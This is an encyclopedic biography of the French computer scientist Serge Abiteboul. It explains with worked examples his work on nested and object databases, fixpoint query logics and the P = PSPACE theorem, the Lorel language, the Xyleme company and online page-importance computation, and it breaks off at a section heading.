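# Serge Abiteboul: from database theory at Inria to digital policy

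## Education and first database research, 1976–1989

Serge Abiteboul, born in Paris in 1953, is a French computer scientist who has worked on databases since the late 1970s, mostly at the public research institute Inria. He told Schafer in *Au cœur des données* (2014) that a year of lectures at the Collège de France in 2011–2012 turned him towards the social side of computing. He later sat on the council that advises the French government on digital matters and on the board of the telecoms regulator. In the 2014 interview, he said he sometimes heard almost the same question in a research seminar and in a council meeting.

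### Tables and logic

A database management system stores data and answers questions about it. In the 1970s Ted Codd, a researcher at IBM, proposed the relational model, which organises all data in two-dimensional tables, called relations, and lets users ask questions in a language derived from first-order logic. Mathematicians had developed that logic at the end of the nineteenth century to formalise the language of mathematics. It uses "and", "or" and "not", with "there exists" and "for all" applied to individual objects. In his inaugural lecture at the Collège de France, *Data Sciences*, Abiteboul explained the idea with a small cinema guide made of two relations.

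Film:

| Title | Director | Actor |
|---|---|---|
| Casablanca | M. Curtiz | Humphrey Bogart |
| Casablanca | M. Curtiz | Peter Lorre |
| Les 400 coups | F. Truffaut | Jean-Pierre Léaud |
| Star Wars | G. Lucas | Harrison Ford |

Screening:

| Title | Theatre | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Casablanca | Lucernaire | 19:00 |
| Casablanca | Studio | 20:00 |
| Star Wars | Sel | 20:30 |
| Star Wars | Sel | 22:15 |

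Suppose that a user wants to know where and when a film with Humphrey Bogart is showing. In first-order logic the query is:

∃t ∃d ( Film(t, d, "Humphrey Bogart") ∧ Screening(t, x, y) )

The formula is true when there exist a title t and a director d such that the row (t, d, Humphrey Bogart) is in Film and the row (t, x, y) is in Screening. The variables x and y are called free because no "there exists" governs them. The query returns every theatre x and time y that make the formula true, which here are the Lucernaire at 19:00 and the Studio at 20:00.

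The formula specifies the answer but not how to find it, so the system translates the formula into operations on tables. A selection keeps the one row of Film that has Bogart in it, and a projection reduces that row to its title. A join then matches the title against Screening, which yields two rows, and a last projection leaves only theatres and times. Commercial systems use SQL, which expresses the same queries in a form closer to English. In much of his work in the 1980s, Abiteboul tried to keep the convenience of describing an answer without saying how to find it, for data that does not fit easily into flat tables.

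### From Télécom Paris to Los Angeles

He makes no claim to an early vocation. He told Schafer that he knew nothing about computing when he began his studies, that he would have preferred literature to the scientific preparatory classes he took, and that he entered the engineering school Télécom Paris because it was the best school to have accepted him. Computing there was tinkering, in his account: students learned to program by trial and error and heard nothing of the theory underneath. For his third year, 1976–1977, he went on an exchange to the Technion in Haifa, and chose computer science because that choice allowed him to spend a year in Israel. It was at the Technion that he first met formal languages, algorithms and the theory of complexity, which deals with how much time and memory a computation needs. (The Télécom diploma dates from 1977 according to Abiteboul, in his *CV*, and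 from 1978 according to Schafer's interview.)

Abiteboul spent his military service teaching at an army signals school in Rennes. Afterwards, he did not want to become an engineer and was eager to travel. He took a post as a teaching assistant in Los Angeles and began a PhD at the University of Southern California under Seymour Ginsburg, a pioneer of formal language theory, the mathematical study of grammars and the strings they generate.

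Abiteboul did not follow his supervisor, Ginsburg, into formal languages. The world centre for that subject was Maurice Nivat's school in France, and he thought it ridiculous to cross the Atlantic when the best work was being done at home. Ginsburg wanted to look into databases, which had barely started as a research area. A newcomer had about fifteen papers to read on databases, against hundreds on formal languages, and Abiteboul, who likes to call himself lazy, readily chose databases. A stronger reason was that he preferred defining his own problems in a new field to working on ones that had defeated others for years. Databases also lay on the border between theoretical and applied computing.

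Abiteboul learned a way of working from Ginsburg, his supervisor. In a tribute published in March 2005, after Ginsburg's death in 2004, he recalled Saturdays at Ginsburg's home, where they always ate spaghetti for lunch and then went through the thesis, with Ginsburg checking every definition, proof and comma. "No one influenced my work more than Seymour", he wrote, adding that he caught himself repeating the same lessons to his own students.

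Abiteboul's thesis, completed in 1982, dealt with algebraic properties of relational databases. He later called it "très rasoir" (very dull). It had no practical motivation, and writing it taught him mainly that purely mathematical work did not satisfy him and that he needed a connection to applications. But he told Schafer that a proof by Ashok Chandra and Moshe Vardi that no algorithm can settle a certain question about constraints on tables was research in the same sense as the first Google search engine. In 1986 he completed a thèse d'État, the higher doctorate of the old French system, at the University of Paris-Sud.

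### Inria and the Verso system

Abiteboul joined Inria's Rocquencourt centre, near Versailles, in 1982, intending to stay in France for a year or two before returning to the United States. Inria is France's public research institute for computer science and applied mathematics, and its researchers hold permanent posts. The senior grade, directeur de recherche, is comparable to a full professorship without the teaching duties and, despite its title, is not a management job. Abiteboul has held the grade as an emeritus since 2019. In *Serge Abiteboul Speaks Out on Building a Research Group in Europe* (2008), he told Winslett that French researchers typically get a permanent post one or two years after the doctorate, which he thought was too early to see whether they like research and are good at it.

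Europe had very few database groups at the time. Abiteboul joined the group François Bancilhon ran at Rocquencourt, where Bancilhon and Michel Scholl were leading development of a system called Verso.

Verso began as an idea about hardware. Its designers assumed that a database spends most of its time moving data between disk and memory, so they wanted a small processor beside the disk to filter out irrelevant data before it reached memory. This filter worked as a finite-state automaton, a simple machine that reads its input in sequence and has a fixed number of internal states. To make the best use of the filter, the team stored related data together in hierarchies, which gave them the idea for a new kind of table.

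Codd's model requires every cell of a table to hold a single indivisible value, a rule that goes by the name of first normal form. In a nested relation, a cell may itself hold a table. Abiteboul, Scholl and colleagues, in *Towards DBMSs for Supporting New Applications*, a conference paper of 1986, illustrated this with a table of movies, each with its theatres, times and actors. In that shape the two relations of the cinema guide become one:

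| Title | Director | Theatres (with times) | Actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casablanca | M. Curtiz | Lucernaire (19:00); Studio (20:00) | Humphrey Bogart; Peter Lorre |
| Les 400 coups | F. Truffaut | *empty* | Jean-Pierre Léaud |
| Star Wars | G. Lucas | Sel (20:30, 22:15) | Harrison Ford |

Each cell in the third column is a small table of theatres, and each theatre has its own smaller table of times. The Bogart query no longer needs a join, since the system can pick the films whose table of actors contains Bogart and read the theatres from the same row. Finding the films with no screening is also simple, since their theatre cells are empty. With flat tables, the user has to subtract the films in Screening from those in Film.

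Abiteboul and Bidoit (1984) had already defined nested tables mathematically in *Non First Normal Form Relations to Represent Hierarchically Organized Data*. They define a format recursively as a string X of ordinary attributes followed by any number of smaller formats, written X(f₁)\*…(fₙ)\*, where the star means "a set of". The format of the table above is TITLE DIRECTOR (THEATRE (TIME)\*)\* (ACTOR)\*. An instance of a format is a finite set of rows, each made up of one ordinary tuple over X and one instance of each smaller format. No two rows may have the same values for X, so X identifies the row. Abiteboul and Bidoit also showed how to translate every such table back into flat ones. A nested table of courses, with the students and books for each, corresponds to a list of courses, a table of courses with students and a table of courses with books, provided that every course in the last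 two tables also appears in the list. Nesting is therefore mostly a convenience, because the designer specifies the connections between the data once and users need not spell them out in every query.

However, the nested table of courses cannot record which student uses which book, because it pairs every student on a course with every book for it. For the same reason, Verso could not convert a flat table with columns A, B and C into the format A(B)\*(C)\*, which would lose the record of which B belongs with which C. Verso could make other rearrangements, such as listing films by theatre instead of theatres by film, but these required sorting, which the filter could not do alone.

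Verso's speed was disappointing. The team dropped the special hardware and ran the filter as software on an ordinary Intel 8086 processor, although it estimated that the hardware would have been more than twenty times faster. The finished system was no faster than commercial products such as Oracle or Ingres. Abiteboul and colleagues still defended the choice, arguing that standard processors were improving too fast for custom hardware to repay its cost. They were more confident about the data model. To their knowledge, Verso was the first running system with nested relations. They also reported that users adjusted quickly to the new tables, but offered no measurements to support this impression.

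### Object identity and IQL

Both flat and nested tables identify things by their values. *Object Databases*, a chapter of the textbook that Abiteboul later wrote with Richard Hull and Victor Vianu, gives the example of a database that identifies people by first and last name. When someone changes their name after marrying, the database no longer links the new name to the old one, and somebody has to correct every row that mentions the old name in every table.

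In an object database, each object consists of a permanent identifier and a value, which may contain the identifiers of other objects. If a person's name changes, only one value has to be updated, and every reference to that person remains valid. Two French actors named Martin whose only film is the same one remain two objects, whereas a relational table that recorded only those facts would merge them into one row. Identifiers also permit cycles, such as a film that refers to its director while the director refers back to the film. A nested table cannot represent a cycle because the nesting would never end. Object databases also have other features from object-oriented programming, notably methods, which are pieces of program stored with the data they act on.

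Bancilhon soon left for industry and founded a company to build an object database, O2. Abiteboul worked on software around O2 and, with Paris Kanellakis, developed a formal model for object databases, with a query language named IQL. In *Object Identity As A Query Language Primitive*, Abiteboul and Kanellakis (1989) used object identifiers to represent data with shared parts and cycles, to manipulate sets, and to express any query that a computer can answer. An IQL program is a collection of rules, and a system can check it for type errors before running it.

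The last of those uses is the least obvious. A query language that can only rearrange values already in the database has limited room for intermediate results, while one that can create new objects has as much as it needs. In the textbook chapter, the three authors state a theorem that a simple object-oriented programming language can express every computable query over relational tables, and they note that the result relies on the instruction that creates objects.

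Matters become harder when the new objects are part of the answer. The chapter gives the example of a query that takes the set {a, b} and returns four new objects joined by arrows into a ring, with alternate objects attached to a and to b. It shows that a language built from loops and object creation cannot express this query. Nothing in the input distinguishes a from b, so exchanging the two must correspond to some rearrangement of the ring, and exchanging them twice must put every object back where it was. But the only rearrangements that fit move each object one place round the ring, in one direction or the other, and doing that twice leaves each object two places from where it started.

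The work with Kanellakis was slow. Abiteboul told Winslett that the two of them wrote out the definition of the model perhaps forty times on the blackboard, each time with slightly cleaner notation, and that he was irritated because he wanted to move on. Looking back, he loved the result and thought the time well spent. (His other main collaboration of those years, with Vianu on fixpoint queries, produced the work he calls his favourite.)

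Object databases sold poorly. Winslett quoted to Abiteboul a remark by Michael Stonebraker, the American researcher who had led the Ingres project, that they were "a zero billion dollar market". Abiteboul replied that Stonebraker knew the industry much better than he did, but that the remark was about industry and had no bearing on the scientific value of the research. He is surely right on that narrow point, since sales figures cannot show whether a theorem is interesting or a data model sound. He acknowledged that he was not disinterested, since his household had made some money from O2.

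The failure of object databases has explanations other than a lack of merit. Vella (2013), in *An object-oriented data and query model*, a doctoral thesis at Sheffield, dates the peak of their development to 2000. One reason Vella gives for their later neglect is the lack of a language that was both declarative and procedural, letting users state what they want and also spell out the steps. Declarative languages did exist, at least in research and in some products. IQL was a rule-based language, and O2 had its own variant of SQL.

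Besides defending the science, Abiteboul called object databases "a very very successful technology" that had spread under other names. His main example was software for storing XML, a text format that marks up data with nested tags. Programs commonly handle an XML document as a tree of objects, so in his view, software that keeps such a tree in permanent storage is an object database. This is a generous definition, but he supported it with a story about a start-up that some venture capitalists had asked him to assess. After half an hour he told the founders that an existing standard for object databases already covered what they were doing. They said they knew that but preferred not to use the term because it was a bad way to raise money.

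## The 1991 theorem on query languages and the 1995 textbook "Foundations of Databases"

First-order queries are cheap to answer, but some simple questions lie beyond them. Take a table Flight in which a row (x, y) records a direct flight from city x to city y. A first-order query can find the pairs of cities that a traveller can link with one stop:

∃z ( Flight(x, z) ∧ Flight(z, y) )

A longer formula covers two stops, and a still longer one covers three, but no first-order formula covers every number of stops. In the late 1980s, Abiteboul and Victor Vianu worked on query languages without this limit. Vianu had also earned his doctorate under Ginsburg in Los Angeles and was teaching at the University of California, San Diego. Their best-known result links two of these languages to one of the main questions of complexity theory.

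### What first-order logic cannot reach

Abiteboul, Vianu and Richard Hull prove the limit in *First Order, Fixpoint, and While*, a chapter of their 1995 textbook. The proof uses a game on two flight maps. One map is a single ring of 2n cities, and the other is two separate rings of n cities each. Each turn, a player named Spoiler picks a city on either map, and a player named Duplicator answers with a city on the other. Duplicator wins if, after r turns, the cities picked on one map have the same direct flights between them as their counterparts on the other.

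When Duplicator can always win, every formula whose quantifiers ("there exists", "for all") nest at most r deep has the same truth value on both maps. Duplicator can always win on large enough rings, because Spoiler would have to trace a whole route between two distant cities to expose the difference, and that takes more than r picks. But a traveller can get everywhere on the first map and not on the second, so no formula of that depth can express whether a traveller can get everywhere. The argument works for any r, which rules out every first-order formula.

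The three authors also show that the restriction lets a database system answer any first-order query with working memory that grows only as the logarithm of the database's size. With enough parallel processors, the system can answer in constant time.

### Repeating a rule

One remedy is to apply a first-order rule again and again until the result stops changing. For the flights, the rule is:

φ(T) = Flight(x, y) ∨ T(x, y) ∨ ∃z ( T(x, z) ∧ Flight(z, y) )

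T is a working table that starts empty. In each round, the system evaluates the formula with the current T and stores the answer as the new T. Suppose there are four cities and the only flights are 1→2, 2→3 and 3→4.

| Round | New pairs in T | Pairs in T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 4) | 3 |
| 2 | (1, 3), (2, 4) | 5 |
| 3 | (1, 4) | 6 |
| 4 | none | 6 |

The fourth round changes nothing, so the six pairs are a fixpoint of the rule, and they are the answer.

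In this example T only grows, and fixpoint logic requires this of every table. A round may add tuples but never remove any, so every query finishes reasonably soon. A table with k columns over n elements has at most nᵏ possible rows, and every round except the last must add at least one, so the table stops changing within nᵏ rounds. For pairs drawn from four cities the limit is 16 rounds, and the path above needed three.

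Partial fixpoint logic drops the requirement. Each round's answer replaces the previous table, so tuples can disappear. *Recursion and Negation*, another chapter of the textbook, shows the difference with a version of the "game of life", a toy model of a population of cells. Four live cells, two blue and two red, border a dead fifth cell. Under the first rule, a dead cell comes alive if at least two live neighbours have the same colour, and takes that colour. The fifth cell therefore comes alive in both colours, and nothing changes after that. A second rule is then added, under which a live cell dies if it has more than three live neighbours. The fifth cell has four, so it dies, comes back to life in the next round, and keeps alternating forever. Partial fixpoint logic leaves the result of such a run undefined, which is why it is called "partial".

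Even a run that settles can take very long. If the n elements of a set have an order, a subset of them can represent a binary number, with a 1 for each element present and a 0 for each one absent. A rule that adds one to this number in every round needs 2ⁿ − 1 rounds to get from the empty set to the full one. With 20 elements, that is more than a million rounds. Memory use still stays small, because the system keeps only the current table, which has at most nᵏ rows. The system can also count the rounds, which takes about nᵏ binary digits, and stop once the count exceeds the number of possible tables, since by then a table must have repeated and the run will never settle.

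These two limits correspond to two standard classes of problems. P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. PSPACE contains those that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Every problem in P is also in PSPACE, because a program needs at least one step to reach each memory cell it uses. Most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is larger. Fixpoint queries stay within P, and partial fixpoint queries stay within PSPACE.

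### The theorem and the problem of order

In 1991, Abiteboul and Vianu proved that fixpoint logic and partial fixpoint logic express the same queries if and only if P = PSPACE. The proof appeared in *Generic Computation and Its Complexity*, a paper for the theory conference STOC, and the journal version followed in 1995 as *Computing with First-Order Logic*.

For data with a built-in order, Neil Immerman and Moshe Vardi had already shown independently that fixpoint logic expresses exactly the queries in P, and Vardi had shown that the partial version expresses exactly those in PSPACE. They did this by simulating a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. The order lets a query list all rows of k elements as in a dictionary and use them as numbers. The textbook gives an example with four elements and k = 4, which yields 256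 numbers. A table with ten columns records the entire computation: four columns for the time, four for the position on the tape, one for the symbol there, and one for the state of the machine if it is at that position.

Databases do not normally provide such an order. Relational systems follow the principle of data independence, which requires that the answer to a query not depend on how the machine stores the data. A Turing machine's input, however, always has an order, because it must be written on the tape in some sequence.

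Without an order on the elements, both logics are surprisingly weak. Neither can determine whether a set has an even number of elements. In a bare set, where the only information is which elements belong to it, a query can distinguish rows of elements only by which entries are equal. For example, the 27 triples over a set {a, b, c} fall into five patterns: all three entries equal, all three different, and three patterns with exactly two equal. Abiteboul and his co-authors show, one step of the computation at a time, that a given program goes through the same steps on all sets above a certain size and stops with the same patterns in its tables. The program therefore gives the same answer for all of these sets, whether their size is even or odd.

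Another proof uses probability. For any yes-or-no query in either logic that names no particular elements, the share of databases with n elements for which the answer is yes tends to either 0 or 1 as n grows. For evenness, the share alternates between 0 and 1, so neither logic can express it.

Neither logic can express evenness on unordered data, although a program can test it in very little time, so neither logic captures its complexity class there. Researchers could prove this without settling whether P and PSPACE differ. By the theorem, however, proving that the two logics differ from each other is exactly as hard as proving that P and PSPACE differ. Such a proof requires a query on unordered data that partial fixpoint logic can express and fixpoint logic cannot, which rules out evenness.

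### How the proof works

One direction of the proof is short. If the two logics are equal on all databases, they are equal on ordered ones, where they express P and PSPACE respectively, so P = PSPACE.

For the other half, suppose that P = PSPACE. The aim is to find, for any partial fixpoint query, a fixpoint query with the same answers. This is hard because the data may have no order, and a query cannot create one among elements that look alike. Abiteboul and Vianu saw that a query can order *groups* of rows instead.

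The grouping depends on how many variables the query uses. A formula can describe a long route with few variables by using them again. For three flights in a row, the names x, y and z are enough:

∃z ( Flight(x, z) ∧ ∃x ( Flight(z, x) ∧ Flight(x, y) ) )

The second "there exists x" starts a new use of the letter. The rounds of a fixpoint query similarly amount to longer and longer first-order formulas that reuse a fixed number k of variables. If no formula with k variables can distinguish two rows of k elements, each of the query's tables always contains both rows or neither.

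A fixpoint query can compute these groups. For simplicity, suppose the input is one table with k columns. The query first divides all rows of k elements into those in the table and those outside it. It then applies the formulas of the original query to the current groups. If the result includes only some members of a group, the query splits that group in two. There can be at most nᵏ groups, so the splitting stops after a polynomial number of steps. The query orders the groups by numbering them as they appear.

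In a bare set with two or more elements, the pairs always form two groups, those with equal entries and those with unequal ones. With four elements, the groups contain four and twelve pairs. On the path 1→2→3→4, by contrast, every city has its own description. The first has no incoming flight, the second has one from a city without incoming flights, and so on. All 16 pairs therefore end up in separate groups, so the query has recovered a complete order from the flights.

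Since the original query never splits a group, a system can replace each group by its number and run the query on the numbers, which have an order. This run needs only polynomial memory. The proof assumes P = PSPACE, so an algorithm can also compute the result in polynomial time, and by the theorem of Immerman and Vardi a fixpoint query can express it. Joining that query to the one that computed the groups gives the fixpoint query that the proof needs. The same construction explains why these queries cannot test whether a bare set has an even number of elements, since sets of 100 and 101 elements reduce to the same few numbers.

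When Winslett asked Abiteboul for his favourite among his own results, he chose this work. He and Vianu had already written several papers on fixpoint logics and were still puzzled that relational languages failed on such simple queries. Then, at a blackboard, they came up with the groups, which mathematicians call equivalence classes, and "suddenly everything started being very clear". He was offhand about the theorem, saying that papers always have to have theorems and that nobody cares about this one, though he conceded that some people seem to. For him the achievement was understanding the classes. That is a fair judgement, since nearly all of the proof depends on the classes, and P and PSPACE come in only at the end.

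### Later work and the open question

Logicians took up the result within months. By November 1991, Dawar, Lindell and Weinstein were studying the two languages as fragments of a logic that permits infinitely long formulas (*Infinitary Logic and Inductive Definability Over Finite Structures*, 1991). Gnatenko included a computer-checked proof of the theorem in a library for Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs line by line (*Descriptive Complexity in Lean*, 2026). The library also contains a proof that fixpoint logic without an order does not capture P.

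Abiteboul and Vianu also looked for ways to do without an order. One is to let a query make arbitrary choices, as in "find one cinema showing *Casablanca*", where any correct cinema will do. A query that can pick elements one at a time can use the sequence of picks as an order. When fixpoint logic is extended with such choices, the programs whose answers never depend on the choices express exactly the queries in P. But no algorithm can decide, for every such program, whether its answer depends on the choices. Other researchers added counting to fixpoint logic. The resulting language can express evenness but still misses some queries in P. When the textbook came out, nobody knew of a language that expresses exactly the queries in P on unordered data, and the logician Yuri Gurevich had conjectured that none exists.

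Whether P equals PSPACE still appears to be an open question in December 2026. NP, the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time, lies between the two, so a proof that P = PSPACE would also show that P = NP. In a blog post of 3 December 2026, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics and said he did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime.

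A proof that P and PSPACE *differ* could arrive without settling P versus NP. OpenAI released AI-generated solutions to hundreds of open problems in October 2026, but *OpenAI Math* (2026), a selection on Fortnow's website, lists no such proof among its 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science. The nearest entry is a way to simulate t steps of a one-tape machine with memory of about t to the power 2/5. If researchers could push that exponent as close to zero as they liked, that would prove P and PSPACE differ.

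### The textbook

Hull, the third author of the textbook, had a doctorate in mathematics from Berkeley and taught at the University of Southern California. Addison-Wesley published the 685-page *Foundations of Databases* in 1995. According to its preface, it is for "an eclectic audience", and the authors took care to convey the intuitions behind the theory. The book became a standard graduate text in database theory.

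After an introductory part, the book covers relational query languages, both those based on logic and those made up of operations on tables. The third part covers constraints, which are conditions the data must satisfy. In the cinema guide, for instance, each title has only one director, and every title in Screening must also appear in Film. Much of this part is about working out which constraints follow from others.

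Recursion is the subject of the fourth part, and its main language is Datalog, in which a query is a list of rules. Two rules are enough for the flights:

Reach(x, y) ← Flight(x, y)

Reach(x, y) ← Reach(x, z), Flight(z, y)

The arrow means "if" and the comma means "and". Plain Datalog has no "not", so it cannot find the pairs of metro stops with no connection between them. First-order logic cannot find them either, because it lacks recursion. The authors combine recursion and negation in three ways: they add loops to the operations on tables, fixpoints to first-order logic, and negation to Datalog. Each resulting language has a version that only adds tuples and a version that can also remove them. The book shows that the three add-only versions express the same queries, and that the three versions with removal are also equivalent to each other. Its claim to unify the field is most convincing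 here, since a result about one style then holds for the other two.

The fifth part covers what each language can express and how much computation its queries require, and it includes the 1991 theorem. The last part has chapters on subjects Abiteboul worked on in the 1980s: incomplete information, nested tables, object databases and data that changes over time.

The book is long but playful. Chapters open with banter between a student named Alice and three characters named Sergio, Riccardo and Vittorio, who are evidently the authors. *Highly Expressive Languages*, which follows the chapter on fixpoint queries, begins with Alice's complaint: "I still cannot check if I have an even number of shoes." Database researchers call the textbook the Alice book. Abiteboul, Hull and Vianu offer all 22 chapters free in the online edition, *Alice's book*. Readers may take one copy for personal use but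 may not post it elsewhere.

The book, subtitled "The Logical Level", mainly omits implementation. It has no chapters on how a system lays out data on disk, keeps simultaneous users from interfering with each other, or recovers from a crash. SQL shares a single chapter with other practical languages. The book also predates XML. *Web Data Management*, a textbook by Abiteboul, Manolescu and colleagues (2011), starts from XML instead of tables and covers XML query languages, the rules that describe a document's permitted structure, and the evaluation of queries over such documents.

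## Web data, the company Xyleme and the Collège de France, 1995–2013

Relational tables suit data whose structure has been designed in advance, but the early Web was full of data without such a design. Abiteboul told Schafer that he discovered the Web at its birth and immediately thought it could bring databases out of the basement and open them to the whole world. He and a student wrote O2Web, which let people access an O2 object database through the Web. At the time, Inria's report on future research covered the Web in one paragraph of a subsection.

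From 1995 to 1997 Abiteboul was a visiting professor at Stanford, where he worked on querying data with no fixed layout. American military agencies funded some of his research in the United States, including this work, but he said he had always chosen the research himself.

### Semistructured data and Lorel

A relational system needs a schema, a description of the tables and their columns, before it can hold any data. Abiteboul, Quass and colleagues, in *The Lorel Query Language for Semistructured Data* (1997), dealt with data that has some structure but is too irregular for a schema. Such data often appears when someone merges several sources. Their example is a restaurant guide that draws on newspaper reviews, guidebooks and personal Web pages:

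| Name | Category | Address | Zip code | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chef Chu | gourmet | one, with separate street and city | the number 92310, inside the address | *missing* |
| Saigon | Vietnamese | two, each a single piece of text | the text "92310", outside the addresses | cheap |
| McDonald's | fast food | *missing* | *missing* | cheap |

The Stanford group stored such data as a labelled graph. Every item is an object. An atomic object has a value, such as the text "cheap", while a complex object has only arrows to other objects, each with a label such as "address" or "price". A missing field is an absent arrow, and Saigon's two addresses are two arrows with the same label. Arrows can also form a cycle, as when the guide lists Saigon as near Chef Chu and Chef Chu as near Saigon. Since the labels are part of the data, each restaurant can have its own set of them.

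In Lorel, a user can ask for the restaurants in zip code 92310 as follows:

select Guide.restaurant.name
where Guide.restaurant(.address)?.zipcode = 92310

The dots describe a path along the arrows, starting from the object named Guide. The question mark makes the address step optional, so the path leads to the zip code whether it is inside an address or directly under the restaurant. Lorel also converts between text and numbers before comparing them. The query therefore returns Chef Chu and Saigon. McDonald's has no zip code, so it fails the condition but doesn't cause an error, as a missing field or type mismatch would in SQL. A user who knows even less about the data can write % to match any field, for example to find restaurants with the word "cheap" anywhere among their details.

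Because of this tolerance, a user who misspelled a label got an empty answer and no warning. Lorel also could not restructure data to arbitrary depth, as the rival language UnQL could. Abiteboul and colleagues accepted that limit because they wanted a language that was easy to use.

They defined Lorel as an extension of OQL, the standard query language for object databases, and built one version on top of O2. The work proved well timed, since an XML document is also a tree of labelled parts. *XML Query Languages*, by researchers at AT&T and Bell Labs, compared Lorel with three other languages to identify the essential features of an XML query language. According to Abiteboul's CV, the citation index CiteSeer placed the Lorel paper among its 100 most cited articles of all time.

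Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google, were students in the same Stanford group. Abiteboul said in his 2012 lecture at the Collège de France that their way of ranking pages won him over immediately, but two years later he told Schafer that their ideas had not seemed so revolutionary at first, because they reused an algorithm from IBM. In both accounts, he had doubts about the size of the index, which Google meant to keep in memory. When they gave him a demonstration some months later, he typed "Rodin" into Google and Infoseek, then a leading search engine, and found Google's results far better.

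### The bet on XML

Xyleme began when François Bancilhon, by then in industry, asked what use semistructured data would be to companies. Abiteboul told Winslett that he took the question as a challenge. He and Bancilhon held regular telephone meetings about starting a company, and Sophie Cluet, a colleague at Inria, joined them. *Xyleme*, a set of slides by Amann, one of the participants, dates the research project to October 1999 and the company to October 2000. The name is French for xylem, the tissue that carries and stores water in wood.

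*A dynamic warehouse for the XML data of the Web*, the Xyleme project's preliminary report, announced that "XML is coming!" Researchers from Inria, Mannheim, Orsay and the CNAM in Paris intended to store all the XML data on the planet, though they admitted that this was not yet a very big challenge because there was so little of it. A search engine could only find pages containing certain words. With the data in one place, a system could also compare a page with its earlier versions and join information from different sites, which would have been too slow across the live Web. A user could ask for everything a shop had added to its catalogue since January, or for a weekly list of the top 20 new documents about XML.

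Different sites would use different tags for the same things, and the team hoped to reconcile them automatically using thesauruses. But the business depended on whether people would publish in XML at all, which the team couldn't control. According to Cover Pages' *Xyleme Project* (2001), the company was still telling customers in March 2001 that the Web was moving to XML with support from Microsoft, IBM and Oracle.

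Abiteboul told Winslett that Xyleme's founders had had "the crazy idea that XML would conquer the world" within five years, and that "of course we were wrong". But companies had large amounts of XML in their own files, so Xyleme began selling software to index and query those files. The newspaper *Le Monde* put its entire archive on the system. Abiteboul said that the product ran very fast because the team had designed it for the whole Web and no company had nearly as much data, but he gave no figures.

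Abiteboul spent about five years on Xyleme. He enjoyed the beginning, but then managers started telling him that his improvements cost too much or that customers did not want them. Selling the same thing repeatedly seemed to him the opposite of research, and he went back to research as soon as he could. The company later became Xyleme Inc., which its eventual buyer, MadCap Software, describes as founded in 2004. By then it was a different business, and it came to specialise in managing training material. Slator's *MadCap Software Acquires Xyleme* (2024) reports that the sale closed in December 2023.

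### Ranking pages without storing the Web

Xyleme's crawler, the program that fetched pages, needed a way to identify important pages so that it could fetch them first and refresh them often. Google's measure of a page's importance is the share of visits it would receive in the long run from someone clicking on links at random. Equivalently, each page's importance is divided equally among the pages it links to, and a page's importance is the sum of the shares it receives.

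Take a Web of three pages, in which A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. If a, b and c are their importances, then:

a = c,  b = a/2,  c = a/2 + b,  a + b + c = 1

The solution is 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for C. For billions of pages, a program starts with equal values and applies the equations repeatedly until the values settle. The answer is therefore a fixpoint, like the answers to the queries Abiteboul had studied with Vianu. Six or seven rounds are enough in practice, but the program needs a stored copy of every link, and each computation could take hours or days. Xyleme's first ranking program worked this way, and the company could not afford Google's machines.

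Abiteboul and two students, Mihai Preda and Gregory Cobena, found a way to compute the same values during the crawl. They first published it in March 2002, according to Cobéna (2002). Abiteboul, Preda and Cobena gave the full account in 2003, in *Adaptive On-Line Page Importance Computation*. Each page has an amount of "cash" and a "history", which starts at zero. When the crawler visits a page, the program does three things:

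1. It adds the page's cash to the page's history.
2. It divides that cash equally among the pages that the page links to.
3. It sets the page's own cash to zero.

Suppose the three pages start with two units of cash each and the crawler visits them in the order A, B, C:

| Page visited | Cash of A, B, C afterwards | History of A, B, C afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| *start* | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| A | 0, 3, 3 | 2, 0, 0 |
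| B | 0, 0, 6 | 2, 3, 0 |
| C | 6, 0, 0 | 2, 3, 6 |
| A | 0, 3, 3 | 8, 3, 6 |
| B | 0, 0, 6 | 8, 6, 6 |
| C | 6, 0, 0 | 8, 6, 12 |

Every later round repeats the second one and adds 6, 3 and 6 to the histories, which is 40%, 20% and 40% of the amount added in that round. The uneven start therefore matters less and less. After ten rounds the shares of the total history are 38%, 21% and 41%, and after a hundred they are within 0.2 percentage points of the exact values.

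The proof rests on simple bookkeeping. A page's cash can come only from its starting amount or from pages that link to it, and the page either still holds it or has recorded it in its history. For every page j, therefore:

history(j) + cash(j) = starting cash(j) + Σ history(i) / links(i)

The sum covers the pages i that link to j, and links(i) is the number of links on page i. For page C in the last row of the table, the left side is 12 + 0 and the right side is 2 + 8/2 + 6, so both equal 12. Because the total cash never changes while the histories grow without limit, dividing both sides by the total history shrinks the two cash terms towards zero and leaves the equation for importance.

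This argument holds for any order of visits, provided that the crawler keeps returning to every page. A page that waits longer accumulates more cash to pass on. The program needs only the links on the page it has just fetched, so it never has to store the graph. To handle pages that have no links, the team added an imaginary page that links to every other page and receives a link from each of them.

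The order of visits affects the speed. In tests on an artificial Web of 100,000 pages, always visiting the page with the most cash worked much better than choosing at random. For the most important tenth of the pages, it also beat the standard method. On the real Web, a crawl lasting several months on two to eight PCs discovered a billion addresses and read 400 million pages. The program could even estimate the importance of pages it had never read, because they had received cash from other pages.

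The real Web also changes during a crawl, which can make old data misleading, so the team counted only the cash from a recent period. They settled on three months, because the estimated importance of some pages fluctuated when the period was too short and the program reacted slowly to changes when it was too long. They concluded that the results were good enough for a commercial system, but they based this on what they called limited human checking. This is weaker evidence than their tests on artificial data, where they could compare each estimate with the exact value.

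Xyleme used a variant of the method in its crawlers but had dropped it by the time of the Winslett interview in 2006, which is unsurprising since the company no longer searched the Web. Apache Nutch, an open-source crawler, also includes a variant and cites the 2003 paper.

### Active XML, Webdam and a change of laboratory

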